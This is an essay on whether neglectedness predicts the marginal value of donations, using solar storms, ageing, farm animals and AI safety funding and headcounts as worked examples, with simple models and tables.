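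But a letter of interest takes little effort to write, and many of the groups were looking for new funders because governments had cut foreign aid. Some of the requests may have been for existing work with a new label. ClimateWorks took full proposals from 78 organisations, and its *Meet the grantees from our global call for extreme heat solutions* reports awards of $9.3 million, less than half of 1% of what applicants had asked for. That figure depends on the foundation's budget as well as the quality of the proposals, so it doesn't show how much money the field could use. That amount is very likely more than $9.3 million, but it may be far less than $2 billion.

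Given time, donors can also pay to build a field's capacity to use money. A donor who wanted results within a year had good reason to avoid funding work on extreme heat in 2022, but one who could wait five years might have done well to hire staff for a promising local group and give it larger grants once the staff had learned the job.

### Why competition helps firms more than charities

Economists generally expect firms in a competitive market to grow until their cost per unit stops falling. Suppose a factory makes a million bolts a year at a cost of $1 each and could make two million at 80 cents each. It can borrow money to expand, charge 90 cents and take customers from its rivals. In some industries, such as water supply, the cost per unit keeps falling until one company serves everybody, which economists call a natural monopoly.

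Charities are under much less pressure of this kind. Suppose a charity prevents a case of blindness for $1,000 and could do it for $800 if it were twice as large. Its patients don't pay, so they can't reward it for cutting its costs. Donors could, but most never compare costs, and the charity would have trouble proving that its costs will fall. 80,000 Hours warns that a charity may therefore never raise enough to reach diminishing returns. Charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation are exceptions, because many of their donors follow cost-effectiveness estimates and might give more if the cost of saving a life fell.

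This argument explains why a charity could remain too small, but it can't show how many do. 80,000 Hours guessed that the effective altruism community was putting too much into founding new projects compared with expanding small ones, because people assume returns start to diminish after the first few employees rather than the first few hundred. If so, a donor who wants to help the thirty people worried about solar storms should probably expand whatever organisation they already have before paying for a new one.

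### Do whole fields work this way?

An organisation can have increasing returns without its whole field having them. 80,000 Hours says in its framework for comparing problems that whole problem areas normally have diminishing returns, and that increasing returns are more likely within organisations. It accepts that a very small field might have increasing returns, but isn't sure even of that, because the first people to work on a problem also find out whether anyone can solve it.

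New fields can often borrow what they need from older ones, but some can do so more easily, which helps explain the difference. People hired by a university's engineering department to study solar storms would start with an office, an accountant and colleagues who understand transformers. Work on baitfish is harder to fit into an existing organisation. Animal charities know how to run campaigns against companies, but those campaigns need customers who care about animals, and Šimčikas doubted that bait companies have many. He thought the charities' experience of lobbying governments would be more useful. The number of people already working on a problem is therefore a poor guide to its set-up costs.

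Feng argues that increasing returns can also continue long after a field becomes large. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng expects further investment to bring better grids, more storage and more charging stations, which would make solar panels more useful. That may be right, but falling costs support the argument less than they seem to. If each doubling of production cuts costs by a similar percentage, a million extra panels lowered costs much more when the industry was small than they do now.

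Feng accepts that early money in a neglected field may attract other donors, while money in a crowded one seldom changes what anyone else does. A similar effect could give the ten people a reason to join the field of 50, even though they would achieve nothing there by themselves. Suppose their arrival might attract another 140 people, and all 150 would otherwise work on the risk where each person produces 0.3 units. If the 140 follow, the field yields 100 units and the world loses the 45 that the 150 would have produced elsewhere, a net gain of 55. If nobody follows, the world loses the 3 units that the ten would have produced. The ten should therefore go if they have more than about a 5% chance of attracting the other 140.

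The 5% has to be the chance that the pioneers *cause* the others to come, which makes it harder to reach than it sounds. If the 140 were coming anyway, the field would still be ten people short without the pioneers, but they could wait and join last at much less risk. If 150 were coming anyway, the pioneers would add nothing.

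## What a lack of support says about whether a concern is sound

A concern may have few backers because other people examined it and decided it wasn't worth working on. Perhaps only thirty people worry about solar storms because engineers, insurers and foundations have studied the danger and concluded that it is small, or that nobody can do much about it. The thirty could be sincere and still be wrong. If enough people hear about an idea, at least thirty of them will usually believe it, whether or not it is true.

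Because of diminishing returns, a dollar for solar storms does more good when few other dollars have gone there. But it may still do less good than a dollar for pandemics, because other donors may have had good reasons for sending their money elsewhere. Feng points out that low funding can be a sign that a problem is intractable or has no projects that could grow, in which case more people might achieve little.

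### If everyone else chooses well

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* works through the objection with a simple model. Suppose the good done by work on a problem is

(P + u) × ln R,

where R is the money the problem gets, P is as much of its importance and tractability as a particular donor can see, and u is whatever the donor can't see. The hidden part may be positive or negative, and it averages zero. One more dollar then does (P + u) / R of good.

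Suppose all the other donors share this one's values, know both u and P, and give where the next dollar does the most good. If a dollar did more against eruptions than against pandemics, they would move money to eruptions until it no longer did. In the end, the next dollar does equal good on every problem that gets any money, and the problems with less money have less merit. A problem with no money is worse than the rest, because somebody would have funded it if its first dollar would have done as much good as a dollar elsewhere.

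The table gives an invented example in which returns start at a finite level and are nearly logarithmic after the first few million dollars.

| Risk | Money it gets | Lives saved per $1 million at the start | Lives saved per $1 million now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | $99 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| Eruption | $9 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| Solar storm | None | 50 | 50 |

The eruption gets an eleventh as much money as the pandemic, but the next dollar does no more good there than it would for the pandemic. A donor who always chose the most neglected risk would fund work on the solar storm and save half as many lives as they would by funding work on either of the other two.

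This may be roughly true of GiveWell's recommended charities, since many of their donors read the same cost-effectiveness estimates. In most other cases the assumptions are too strong, and relaxing them restores some or all of the link.

If other donors give at random, or have values unrelated to this donor's, a small budget is no evidence about u. The next dollar is then worth P / R in expectation, so it is worth ten times as much on a problem that looks equally good but has a tenth of the money. The usual formula, S × T / R, works the same way when people treat tractability as unrelated to funding.

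More realistically, donors respond to merit but make mistakes. Suppose funding is proportional to merit apart from random errors, and merit and error contribute equally to the variation in funding on a logarithmic scale. A problem with a tenth of another's funding then typically has about three times its marginal value, instead of ten times.

Some people defend neglectedness as a way to choose only between problems that look equally important and tractable, but this works only if other donors know no more than the person comparing. Suppose two problems look equally good, and one gets $10 million while the other gets $1 million. If a donor infers from the low funding that the second problem is probably a quarter as promising as it looks, its tenfold advantage falls to 2.5. To cancel the advantage, the donor would have to infer that the problem is only a tenth as promising as it looks. That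 is a lot to infer from other people's budgets, unless those people are well informed and want the same things.

In the three-factor framework, any such doubts have to go into tractability, because neglectedness is only a count of resources. If neglect were no guide to marginal impact, problems with a tenth of the resources would also tend to have a tenth of the scale or tractability. According to the post, 80,000 Hours gave nearly constant tractability scores to the problems it ranked. That comes close to assuming that other people's reluctance to fund a problem is no evidence of how solvable it is.

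### Who has looked

How much a lack of support should count against a concern depends mainly on whether anyone examined it. Suppose there are 1,000 concerns, each with a 10% chance of being sound, so about 100 are sound and 900 are not. Competent outsiders examine them all and take up 80% of the sound ones and, by mistake, 5% of the unsound ones. They pass over 20 sound concerns and 855 unsound ones, so a concern they passed over has a 20 in 875 chance of being sound, or about 2.3%.

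But usually nobody knows whether outsiders examined a concern. If there was only a 10% chance that they did, then outsiders never examined most of the concerns that lack support, and the lack of support is very weak evidence against them.

| Chance that outsiders examined the concern | Chance that it is sound, given that no outsider took it up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 6.4% |
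| 90% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 2.3% |

Even a definite rejection only cuts the chance that a concern is sound by a factor of about four. If returns are logarithmic and the group is a hundred times smaller than its rivals, the next dollar could still do more good if spent on the small group's concern.

The number of people who decline to support a concern matters less than whether they reached their own conclusions. If two groups of outsiders examine a concern independently and both decline to support it, the chance that it is sound falls to about 0.5%. If the second group only reads the first group's report before declining, the chance stays at 2.3%, where it stood after the first group declined. It would stay there even if fifty foundations did the same. The outsiders' aims also matter. Suppose they care little about the beneficiaries of a certain kind of concern, and so would take up only 20%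 of the sound ones. If they examine such a concern and decline to support it, the chance that it is sound falls only from 10% to 8.6%.

People often overestimate how likely they are to have heard about something. In an op-ed for Illinois Times, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen over the previous two decades, because he would have heard about it by now. It had fallen a great deal, but the news had hardly covered it. The same reasoning works for whether a sports team has traded its star player, because reporters would announce a trade at once. News of a serious danger from solar storms is probably less likely to reach a donor than news of a trade, but more likely than news of the fall in poverty. The donor could ask whether a power company or an insurer has assessed the danger, what it concluded, and how long ago.

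Popularity isn't good evidence of soundness either. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* describes Scared Straight, an American program that tried to frighten young offenders away from crime by taking them to meet prisoners. It had plenty of support and inspired a successful television series. But when researchers combined the results of trials, they found that it did more harm than doing nothing.

### How much other donors miss

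Economists call a financial market efficient when traders notice bargains so quickly that an outsider can rarely find one. In *Broad market efficiency* (GiveWell, 2013), Karnofsky asks how far the same is true of doing good, where people may work for recognition or pride as well as money.

Karnofsky had expected to find many good projects that lacked funding, because he thought charities got money for good stories rather than good ideas. After several years of searching, he thought good projects were more likely to be funded already than he had expected. In 2012, GiveWell's best guess at a promising but ignored field was meta-research, the study of how to make research more reliable. GiveWell could find no major foundation working on it. When it looked more closely, it found that several major funders were interested and that others were already paying for such projects as part of their work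 on particular subjects.

Even far-fetched catastrophes can attract substantial funding. Tens of millions of dollars were going to asteroid detection, and the US government's budget for defence against biological weapons had grown from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in 2010. People had also told GiveWell that such risks were very likely to be neglected, since preventing them takes an unusually analytical and unselfish donor, but Karnofsky concluded that it is nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignores. One or two unusual funders can be enough to fill a gap, even for a cause that sounds dull or bizarre, so the only way to know whether a cause is neglected is to find out who is working on it.

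This is evidence against assuming that nobody has looked, but it doesn't show that the money is in the right places. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of insects and other animals, commented that somebody works on nearly every topic, and that what matters is whether enough people do. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had found *major funders* in every promising cause it examined, which suggests that something draws people toward ignored causes. But he also believed that hardly any philanthropists compare causes systematically. If he is right, somebody has probably looked at solar storms, but probably nobody has compared them with pandemics and eruptions and then decided against them.

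*How efficient is the charitable market*, a reply to Karnofsky, guesses that charity is far less efficient than finance. That seems likely, because a trader who spots an underpriced share can get rich, while a donor who spots an overlooked charity gets only satisfaction. A low share price usually means that many experts have valued the company, but a charity's small budget may mean that no expert has heard of it.

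Good work can also lose funding when nobody has changed their mind about it. At the end of 2021, GiveWell (2022) expected to raise more than the roughly $450 million it knew how to spend well. A year later it had a large funding gap, partly because stocks and cryptocurrencies had fallen and donors had less to give.

### Neglect for reasons unrelated to merit

A donor can do better by looking for problems that others neglect for what 80,000 Hours calls "bad reasons" than by counting backers. The most useful of these reasons to look for is that others care less about the people or animals who would benefit. Someone who cares K times as much about an outcome as society does should expect work on it to do about K times as much good, all else equal. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* credits this argument to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and proposes using the difference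 in values instead of neglectedness.

The method is to predict how neglected a problem would be from the difference in values alone. In the model, the value of the next dollar rises with *predicted* neglect at the full rate, as if other donors had given at random, because the difference in values is unrelated to u, the merit that the donor can't see.

Suppose a donor considers work for farm animals as important and tractable as work on a human problem, but the animal work gets a thousandth of the money. Suppose also that the donor cares ten times as much about animals as society does. This difference in values explains a factor of ten in the funding gap, which the donor can count in full. The remaining factor of 100 has some other cause. Other people may have overlooked the problem, but they may also have tried to solve it and failed, so the donor should give that factor much less weight.

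Farm animals are a good test of the argument. According to Todd, donors now spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming. One campaign cost about $85 million over ten years and persuaded hundreds of companies in the United States and the European Union to switch to cage-free eggs. Todd estimates that it spared around a billion hens from cages, which works out at less than 9 cents each, and raised the price of an egg by 1 to 3 cents. The problem clearly wasn't hopeless, so other people probably passed up such a cheap opportunity because they didn't much care about hens.

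But a difference in values doesn't make every project for animals a good one. Campaigners have spent 20 years urging people to give up meat, for example, yet the number of vegetarians and vegans has barely changed. 80,000 Hours limits the argument to projects that society is *almost* willing to fund. If a project is so unacceptable that nobody seriously considers it, there is no limit to how bad it could be.

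One way to measure how much society cares about a benefit is to look at what it pays for the same benefit elsewhere. Suppose a severe solar storm would kill 1,000 people and do $1 billion of damage, and the chance of one is 1% a year. If society normally pays up to $10 million to save a life, preventing these losses would be worth about $110 million a year. If society spends only $1 million, the reason can't be that it doesn't value the victims, who are ordinary people with ordinary property. So the thirty need another explanation, such as the weak political rewards for prevention. Without one, a donor should take more seriously the possibility that the danger is smaller than the thirty think, or that nothing would reduce it much.

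*Neglectedness is not enough* separates neglect that comes from a lack of empathy, as with animals and future people, from neglect that comes from poor reasoning, as with small probabilities. It predicts that poor reasoning will be corrected sooner, because people have an interest in being right about dangers to themselves. Its examples are climate change and AI, which attracted more resources as the risks came to seem more real. Such risks may need only an early push from supporters, while animals may need dedicated supporters for as long as most people don't care about them.

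The essay also considers fields such as forecasting and international cooperation, where neither explanation seems to fit. Researchers would win recognition for progress, and governments would benefit from using it, so the essay concludes that these problems must be intractable. That conclusion is too strong, because political scientists can win recognition for papers that don't help prevent wars, and a government may leave the work of keeping the peace to its neighbors. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who calls such a field neglected to explain the neglect.

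Karnofsky thinks that if a donor sees wonderful opportunities that everyone else ignores, and the only explanation is the donor's very unusual values, this is some reason to doubt those values. People can be wrong about what matters, just as they can be wrong about facts. Tomasik agrees, but says the amount of doubt depends on how far other people are trying to answer the same moral question. Someone who thinks values are largely a matter of personal preference has little reason to change them because others disagree.

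### A large problem that many people think is hopeless

Ageing is a more difficult case than farm animals. It is an enormous, little-studied problem that many scientists consider very hard. A difference in values can't explain its neglect, because everyone ages, including voters, billionaires and scientists. Because so many people would gain from a treatment, a lack of support is more worrying than it would be for hens.

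Ageing research is also less neglected than it looks. Effective Thesis' *Anti-ageing research* notes that research on age-related diseases is flourishing, while relatively few scientists study ageing itself. But research on cancer or dementia can produce methods and findings that also help explain ageing. 80,000 Hours thinks this indirect work has probably produced most of the progress so far. It still counts only direct work when it measures neglectedness, but it lowers the problem's tractability score because others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

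Ageing may still be a good choice. It accounts for about eight times as much ill health as cancer. If it also had a fiftieth as many people working on it as cancer does (an invented figure), one more person would do more good working on ageing, unless it were more than 400 times less tractable. Problems rarely differ that much in tractability, except when nobody knows how to start on one of them.

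Scientists do seem to know how to start on ageing. Coefficient Giving's *Mechanisms of Aging* lists specific research goals that might reduce age-related disease, such as removing senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but don't die. Another goal is to reverse changes in the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Open Philanthropy, as the organisation was then called, expected parts of that to be challenging, but researchers at least have specific experiments to try.

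Judgments that a problem is too hard can also go out of date. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said she had been sceptical about extending life and had no idea how far the research had come until she interviewed Laura Deming, who invests in companies that work on it. If most people who dismiss work on ageing last looked at the research decades ago, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had kept up with it.

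### When a small group deserves an investigation

Investigating a concern costs much less than running a program to address it, so a concern can deserve investigation even if it doesn't deserve a program. In *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Askell (2017) argues that beliefs with little evidence behind them have low "resilience", meaning new evidence could easily change them. In *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information*, Askell (2019) concludes that if two projects have equal expected value, donors should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because they will learn more from it.

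Research is often more valuable when a problem is neglected, but not always. Donors might learn more from a study of solar storms than from another study of a well-known health program. But if the program spends $100 million a year and the study shows that it doesn't work, the finding could lead donors to redirect far more money.

Suppose a program on solar storms would cost $1 million. If the concern is sound, the program would do $6 million worth of good, and otherwise it would do none. The donor could instead spend the $1 million on something that reliably does $1 million worth of good. At a 10% chance of being sound, the program is worth only $600,000, so the donor shouldn't fund it. But suppose an investigation would approve 80% of sound concerns and 5% of unsound ones, like the outsiders in the earlier example. It has a 12.5% chance of approving this one, which would raise the chance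 that the concern is sound to 64% and the value of the program to $3.84 million. The investigation is therefore worth

12.5% × ($3.84 million − $1 million) = $355,000.

If it costs $20,000, the donor should pay for it.

| What is known about the concern | Chance that it is sound | Chance after an investigation approves it | Most that the investigation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has examined it | 10% | 64% | $355,000 |
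| One group examined it and passed | 2.3% | 27% | about $43,000 |
| Two groups independently passed | 0.5% | 7% | Nothing |
| It was far-fetched to begin with | 0.1% | 1.6% | Nothing |

An investigation is worth nothing if no result would change the donor's decision. In this example, that happens when the chance that the concern is sound is below about 1.2%, because the program would be a poor choice even with the investigator's approval. This is the main reason a far-fetched claim doesn't warrant an investigation merely because nobody has done one. Investigating such claims in bulk would also produce many false alarms. Among 1,000 claims that each have a 0.1% chance of being sound, investigators would approve about 50 unsound ones and probably the single sound one.

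Large stakes can get around this limit. If the program would do $6 billion worth of good instead of $6 million, a 0.1% chance of success is worth $6 million, and a donor who maximised expected value would fund it without any investigation. In *Christian Tarsney on future bias*, the philosopher explains that someone who reasons this way can prefer a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome to the certainty of a very good one, a preference many people find hard to accept.

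*My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes a Vox article about a meeting at Google where people argued for work on AI risk. They said that even a minuscule reduction in the risk would do more good than ending poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. The article's writer objected that the same logic could "defend just about anything".

The objection is right about claims whose supporters made up the stakes. Anyone can add three zeros to a claimed benefit, so a claim of enormous stakes with no evidence should get a much lower probability than a modest one. Most ideas for doing good are disappointing, even when they sound sensible. An expert quoted by 80,000 Hours estimates that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated social programs had small or no effects, or did harm. Askell accepts that for someone who starts out this sceptical, an intervention may need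 substantial positive evidence before its expected value is much higher than that of doing nothing.

But some small probabilities of large disasters are worth acting on, which is why people buy fire insurance. The probability should have some basis. The thirty people worried about solar storms can point to the one that blacked out Quebec in 1989, and engineers understand how it happened, which is enough to justify a few days of somebody's time. A group that fears an event nobody has ever observed, through a mechanism no specialist recognises, may deserve a hearing, but it should produce some evidence before a funder spends weeks on its claim.

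Investigators also have limited time, so even reasonable concerns have to compete for it. Funders therefore often take a fairly brief look, as Coefficient Giving did with ageing, before deciding what to research further. A small following is a reason to suspect that nobody has taken such a look. But *Against neglectedness* argues that neglect is much weaker evidence than even a shallow investigation. If someone spends a week on solar storms and finds that utilities have already protected their transformers, it hardly matters how many people are worried.

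## Measuring how neglected a risk is, now and in future

Someone has to decide what to count before a donor can say that thirty people are few. Solar storms are much more neglected if the thirty people working on them are volunteers who meet once a month than if they are engineers with a budget of $30 million a year.

80,000 Hours measures how crowded a problem is by yearly spending, full-time workers or active supporters. In its table, $1 million a year counts the same as 10 workers or 10,000 supporters. If the measures disagree, 80,000 Hours uses the one that makes the problem look most crowded, since that measure probably captures most of the resources. The thirty engineers' budget would therefore count as 300 workers.

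Supporters are the hardest to count. In an autumn 2026 poll, 64% of American voters said it was at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Counting all of them, roughly 100 million people, as supporters would make the risk look about 100 times more crowded than counting its full-time workers does. But most of them do nothing about it. When voters ranked 39 issues by importance, AI came 22nd, about level with crime. That ranking followed a week in which AI's importance to voters had risen as much as in the whole year before, and attention that rises so quickly can also fade quickly.

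### Work that helps by accident and work that hinders

A power company that replaces old transformers to save money also protects its customers against solar storms, even if no one there has heard of the danger. This is *indirect* effort, while the thirty campaigners' work is *direct*. Markets and governments often supply a lot of indirect effort, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether they would solve the problem anyway. It also suggests looking for neglected problems between academic disciplines. Solar storms fall between space physics and electrical engineering, so researchers in each field may leave them to the other.

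Suppose 30 specialists work on protecting the grid from storms, and 5% of the work of the 3,000 engineers who maintain the grid also protects it from storms (the numbers are invented). The engineers contribute as much as 150 specialists, which brings the total effort to 180 people. A newcomer then adds 1/180 to the effort rather than 1/30, and does about a sixth as much good as the number of specialists alone would suggest.

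80,000 Hours normally counts only direct work and accounts for the rest by lowering tractability, as it does for ageing. In this example, doubling the thirty campaigners would raise the total from 180 to 210, which achieves only about a fifth as much as doubling the total to 360. Counting only the thirty, with tractability lowered to reflect this, gives roughly the same answer as counting all 180 and using the tractability of doubling the whole group. It would be a mistake to count only the thirty and then assume that doubling them would double all the useful work.

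Other people may also be working against each other. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a fight between political committees in the American midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from technology investors, to discourage regulation of AI. By October 2026, committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, and Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter.

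Neither the sum of the two sides' spending on AI policy nor the difference between them measures how much another dollar would help. The sum makes the field look crowded, and the difference can make it look empty. In a simple economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. For a given safety budget in this model, another dollar helps most when the opponents spend the same amount. If the safety side has $10 million, another $1 million raises its chance by 2.4 percentage points when its opponents also have $10 million, but by only about 0.8 points when they have either $100 million or $1 million.

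Some spending is hard to classify as either reducing a risk or adding to it. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has raised a reported $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Its goal is to build a safe AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Counting all $8 billion as safety spending makes AI safety look many times better funded than charitable grants suggest, but anyone who thinks the company is bringing the danger closer will count none of it.

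### Where one problem ends and another begins

Any group can look small if an analyst defines it narrowly enough. Suppose an analyst sorts the 50,000 people who worry about pandemics into 2,500 groups of 20, one for each kind of pathogen. Each of these groups is smaller than the group of 30 people who worry about solar storms. A donor who always helps the smallest group would then have to switch from solar storms to a pathogen, even though only the grouping has changed.

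Splitting a problem doesn't distort the estimate if the analyst also splits its scale. If each pathogen accounts for 1/2,500 of the danger, the ratio of stakes to people doesn't change, and neither does the result of S × T / R. The error comes from comparing the harm of all pandemics with the 20 people who study one pathogen, which makes the problem look 2,500 times more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours therefore advises assessing scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both.

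A less obvious error is to leave out shared work. If 40,000 of the 50,000 people work on general defenses, such as vaccine factories and hospital capacity, the average pathogen has only four specialists. But four is far too low a count, because the factories would help against most of the pathogens. Defining a risk narrowly makes this general work count as indirect, so it is easy to leave out.

Sometimes a narrow problem is the better choice. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health, and improving health in Kenya looks better than improving it in Costa Rica. These comparisons are useful to a donor who has already chosen health. But comparing malaria with the whole of education is misleading, because education may have an equally promising part that nobody has separated out. 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated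 person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

A problem that many people work on can also have a neglected solution. When GiveWell started, global health already had large agencies and decades of research, but hardly anyone had used that research to tell individual donors which charities to choose. Someone who judged neglectedness by counting the people working on global health would have missed this gap and seen a reason not to found GiveWell.

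### Everything is neglected compared with something

Some critics think most claims of neglect are useless to donors because nearly every cause gets less than it would in an ideal world. A charity may be right that the world spends far too little on climate change, but charities for almost any other cause could truthfully say the same about theirs. American charitable giving has stayed at about 2% of income for decades, so a dollar that one charity raises usually comes from another.

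Nearly every cause also looks neglected when compared with a better-funded one. Clean energy looks underfunded compared with university education but well funded compared with farm animal welfare. Most charitable causes look neglected compared with the roughly $15 billion a year that Americans spend on ice cream.

The critics advise donors to compare the options they are choosing between, defined as narrowly as possible. Few donors give enough to need a view on "climate" in general, but someone deciding between clean energy and food production learns something from finding that food production gets less funding.

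They also suggest looking at the edge of one's own circle of concern as a shortcut. A person who cares about foreigners as well as compatriots will usually find that foreigners get less help, and a person who cares even about shrimp will find that almost nobody else does. The shortcut applies the argument about unusual values, since whoever is at the edge of one donor's circle is probably outside most other people's.

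However, donors are also least sure of themselves at the edge. By one estimate, stunning shrimp before slaughter could be from 1/600 to more than 1,600 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, depending on how an animal's capacity for welfare changes with its number of neurons. A donor who doubts that shrimp can suffer might pay for research on the question, but can't expect an experiment to settle how much their suffering should matter.

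Others would drop the word "neglected" and just say which project does more good per dollar, but that doesn't help donors who have no such estimate. The circle of concern doesn't help much in choosing between shared risks either, because the victims of a solar storm are no nearer the edge of the circle than the victims of a volcanic eruption.

### How many people work on AI safety

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is a well-documented example of a small concern that grew. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on it full time in 2025. Its author had counted about 400 in 2022. One reader recalled at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI in 2015, as few as in the solar storm group.

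Of the 1,100 people, about 600 work in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed more than 100 organizations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what the author calls an intuitive guess at the number for each.

Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years implies growth of about 40% a year, but some of that increase comes from better counting. The newer list shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the older one showed fewer than 50. A reader inferred that each update finds people who had already been in the field for years, and that the true number may therefore be 50 to 100% higher than the latest count, or 1,650 to 2,200 people. The author attributed part of the revision to the newer model's assumption that every organization has been its present size since it was founded. An undercount is still likely,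 but the reader's estimate of its size is weakly supported.

Some counts for individual organisations are too low and others too high. The analysis lists 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member estimated about 18. It lists 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work there was relevant.

A list of organizations also misses most academics. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the person who produced the 400 figure suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organizations. A count of papers supports this. It uses a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019.

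| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a detectable link to a known safety organization or funder. Most of the others came from people whom a list of such organizations would leave out. Many of these people probably spend only part of their time on safety, and a paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules counts as a safety paper even if it has little to do with a catastrophe.

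The table also shows why it matters whether one counts amounts or shares. The number of safety papers grew more than 100-fold, while their share grew about 25-fold because the conferences also grew. The number of papers on everything else rose from about 2,700 to 11,000. If those papers make AI more powerful, safety researchers have more to deal with than they did when there were very few of them.

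Counts inside the AI companies depend even more on definitions. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a March 2026 estimate by Glass.ai, a firm that searches public profiles and websites. The firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only about 105 at those companies, and none at xAI. Glass.ai counted more kinds of staff, including temporary fellows and people who work on chatbots' effects on mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called Glass.ai's estimate too low but wouldn't give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, and it would make any headcount arbitrary.

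It is unclear whether 1,100 people, or even 2,200, is few, because the answer depends on what AI safety is compared with. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes rough comparisons from a chatbot: about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo program, about 3,000 researchers on the human genome, and one on the law of gravitation.

A better benchmark is another risk that the donor might fund instead. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing the worst pandemics, and a donor considers AI risk ten times as important after accounting for tractability. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does as much good for AI safety as for pandemic prevention when AI safety gets $10 billion a year, and 20 times as much when it gets $500 million. For a donor who considers the two risks equally important and tractable, an extra dollar does the same good on either when AI safety gets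 $1 billion a year.

AI safety may already be near that amount. In March 2026, Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the field, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each grantmaker would be responsible for roughly $17 million to $33 million a year. A field can have plenty of money but too few people who know how to spend it, which is another reason to count resources separately. At Coefficient Giving, grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as the team tripled. A grantmaker there saw little change in how much good each dollar did.

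### Counting money that hasn't arrived

Measuring only current effort can mislead when a field is about to grow. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* defines neglectedness by how much effort others put into a problem, both now and in future.

Suppose two risks will both arrive in ten years. The first gets $10 million this year, and its funding doubles every year. The second gets $20 million every year. The first looks twice as neglected today, but by the time the risks arrive it will have received about $10.2 billion, compared with $200 million for the second. If only the total matters and returns are logarithmic, a dollar does about 51 times as much good on the second risk, even though it looks less neglected now.

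AI safety may be growing in much this way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger, of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend. The projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. But if only 5% went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year, several times what it gets now.

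Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. When Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KQED gives, the same stakes would make those pledges worth about $150 billion. The Economist has put the total promised at $430 billion.

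Charities can lose money they were promised, as happened in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its foundation's grants ended. Gifts from Anthropic's employees are safer because the company has a real product and revenue, but they still depend on the price of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied that an AI model had estimated 10%, but that they would have guessed higher. Many of the field's older donors also hold a lot of AI stock, so a crash could reduce most of the field's income at once.

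Even a small chance of a crash affects how much a donor should rely on the new money. Suppose a field has a 90% chance of ending up with $10 billion and a 10% chance of ending up with $1 billion, or $9.1 billion on average. A dollar does ten times as much good if the field has $1 billion than if it has $10 billion. Averaged over both outcomes, a dollar does about 70% more good than in a field certain to have $9.1 billion. Another person who replied to Chen objected that if the companies crash, AI may also be advancing more slowly, and safety money might then be less urgent.

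### Does expected money make early work worth less or more?

The example of the two risks suggests that early work on AI safety is worth less than it looks, since later donors will pay for the easy projects anyway. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a group that watches for new pathogens, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to give. Splitting the gift evenly would bring the totals to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. Giving it all this year instead would raise this year's total by 9% and lower next year's by only 1%. Kaufman wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder arrived.

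These answers are compatible because they compare different things. Kaufman has already chosen the charity and is deciding when to give. The two-risk example is about which cause to choose. A donor can believe that money for AI safety does more good now than it will in two years, and also that it does less good than money for reducing a risk that no rich donors are about to start funding.

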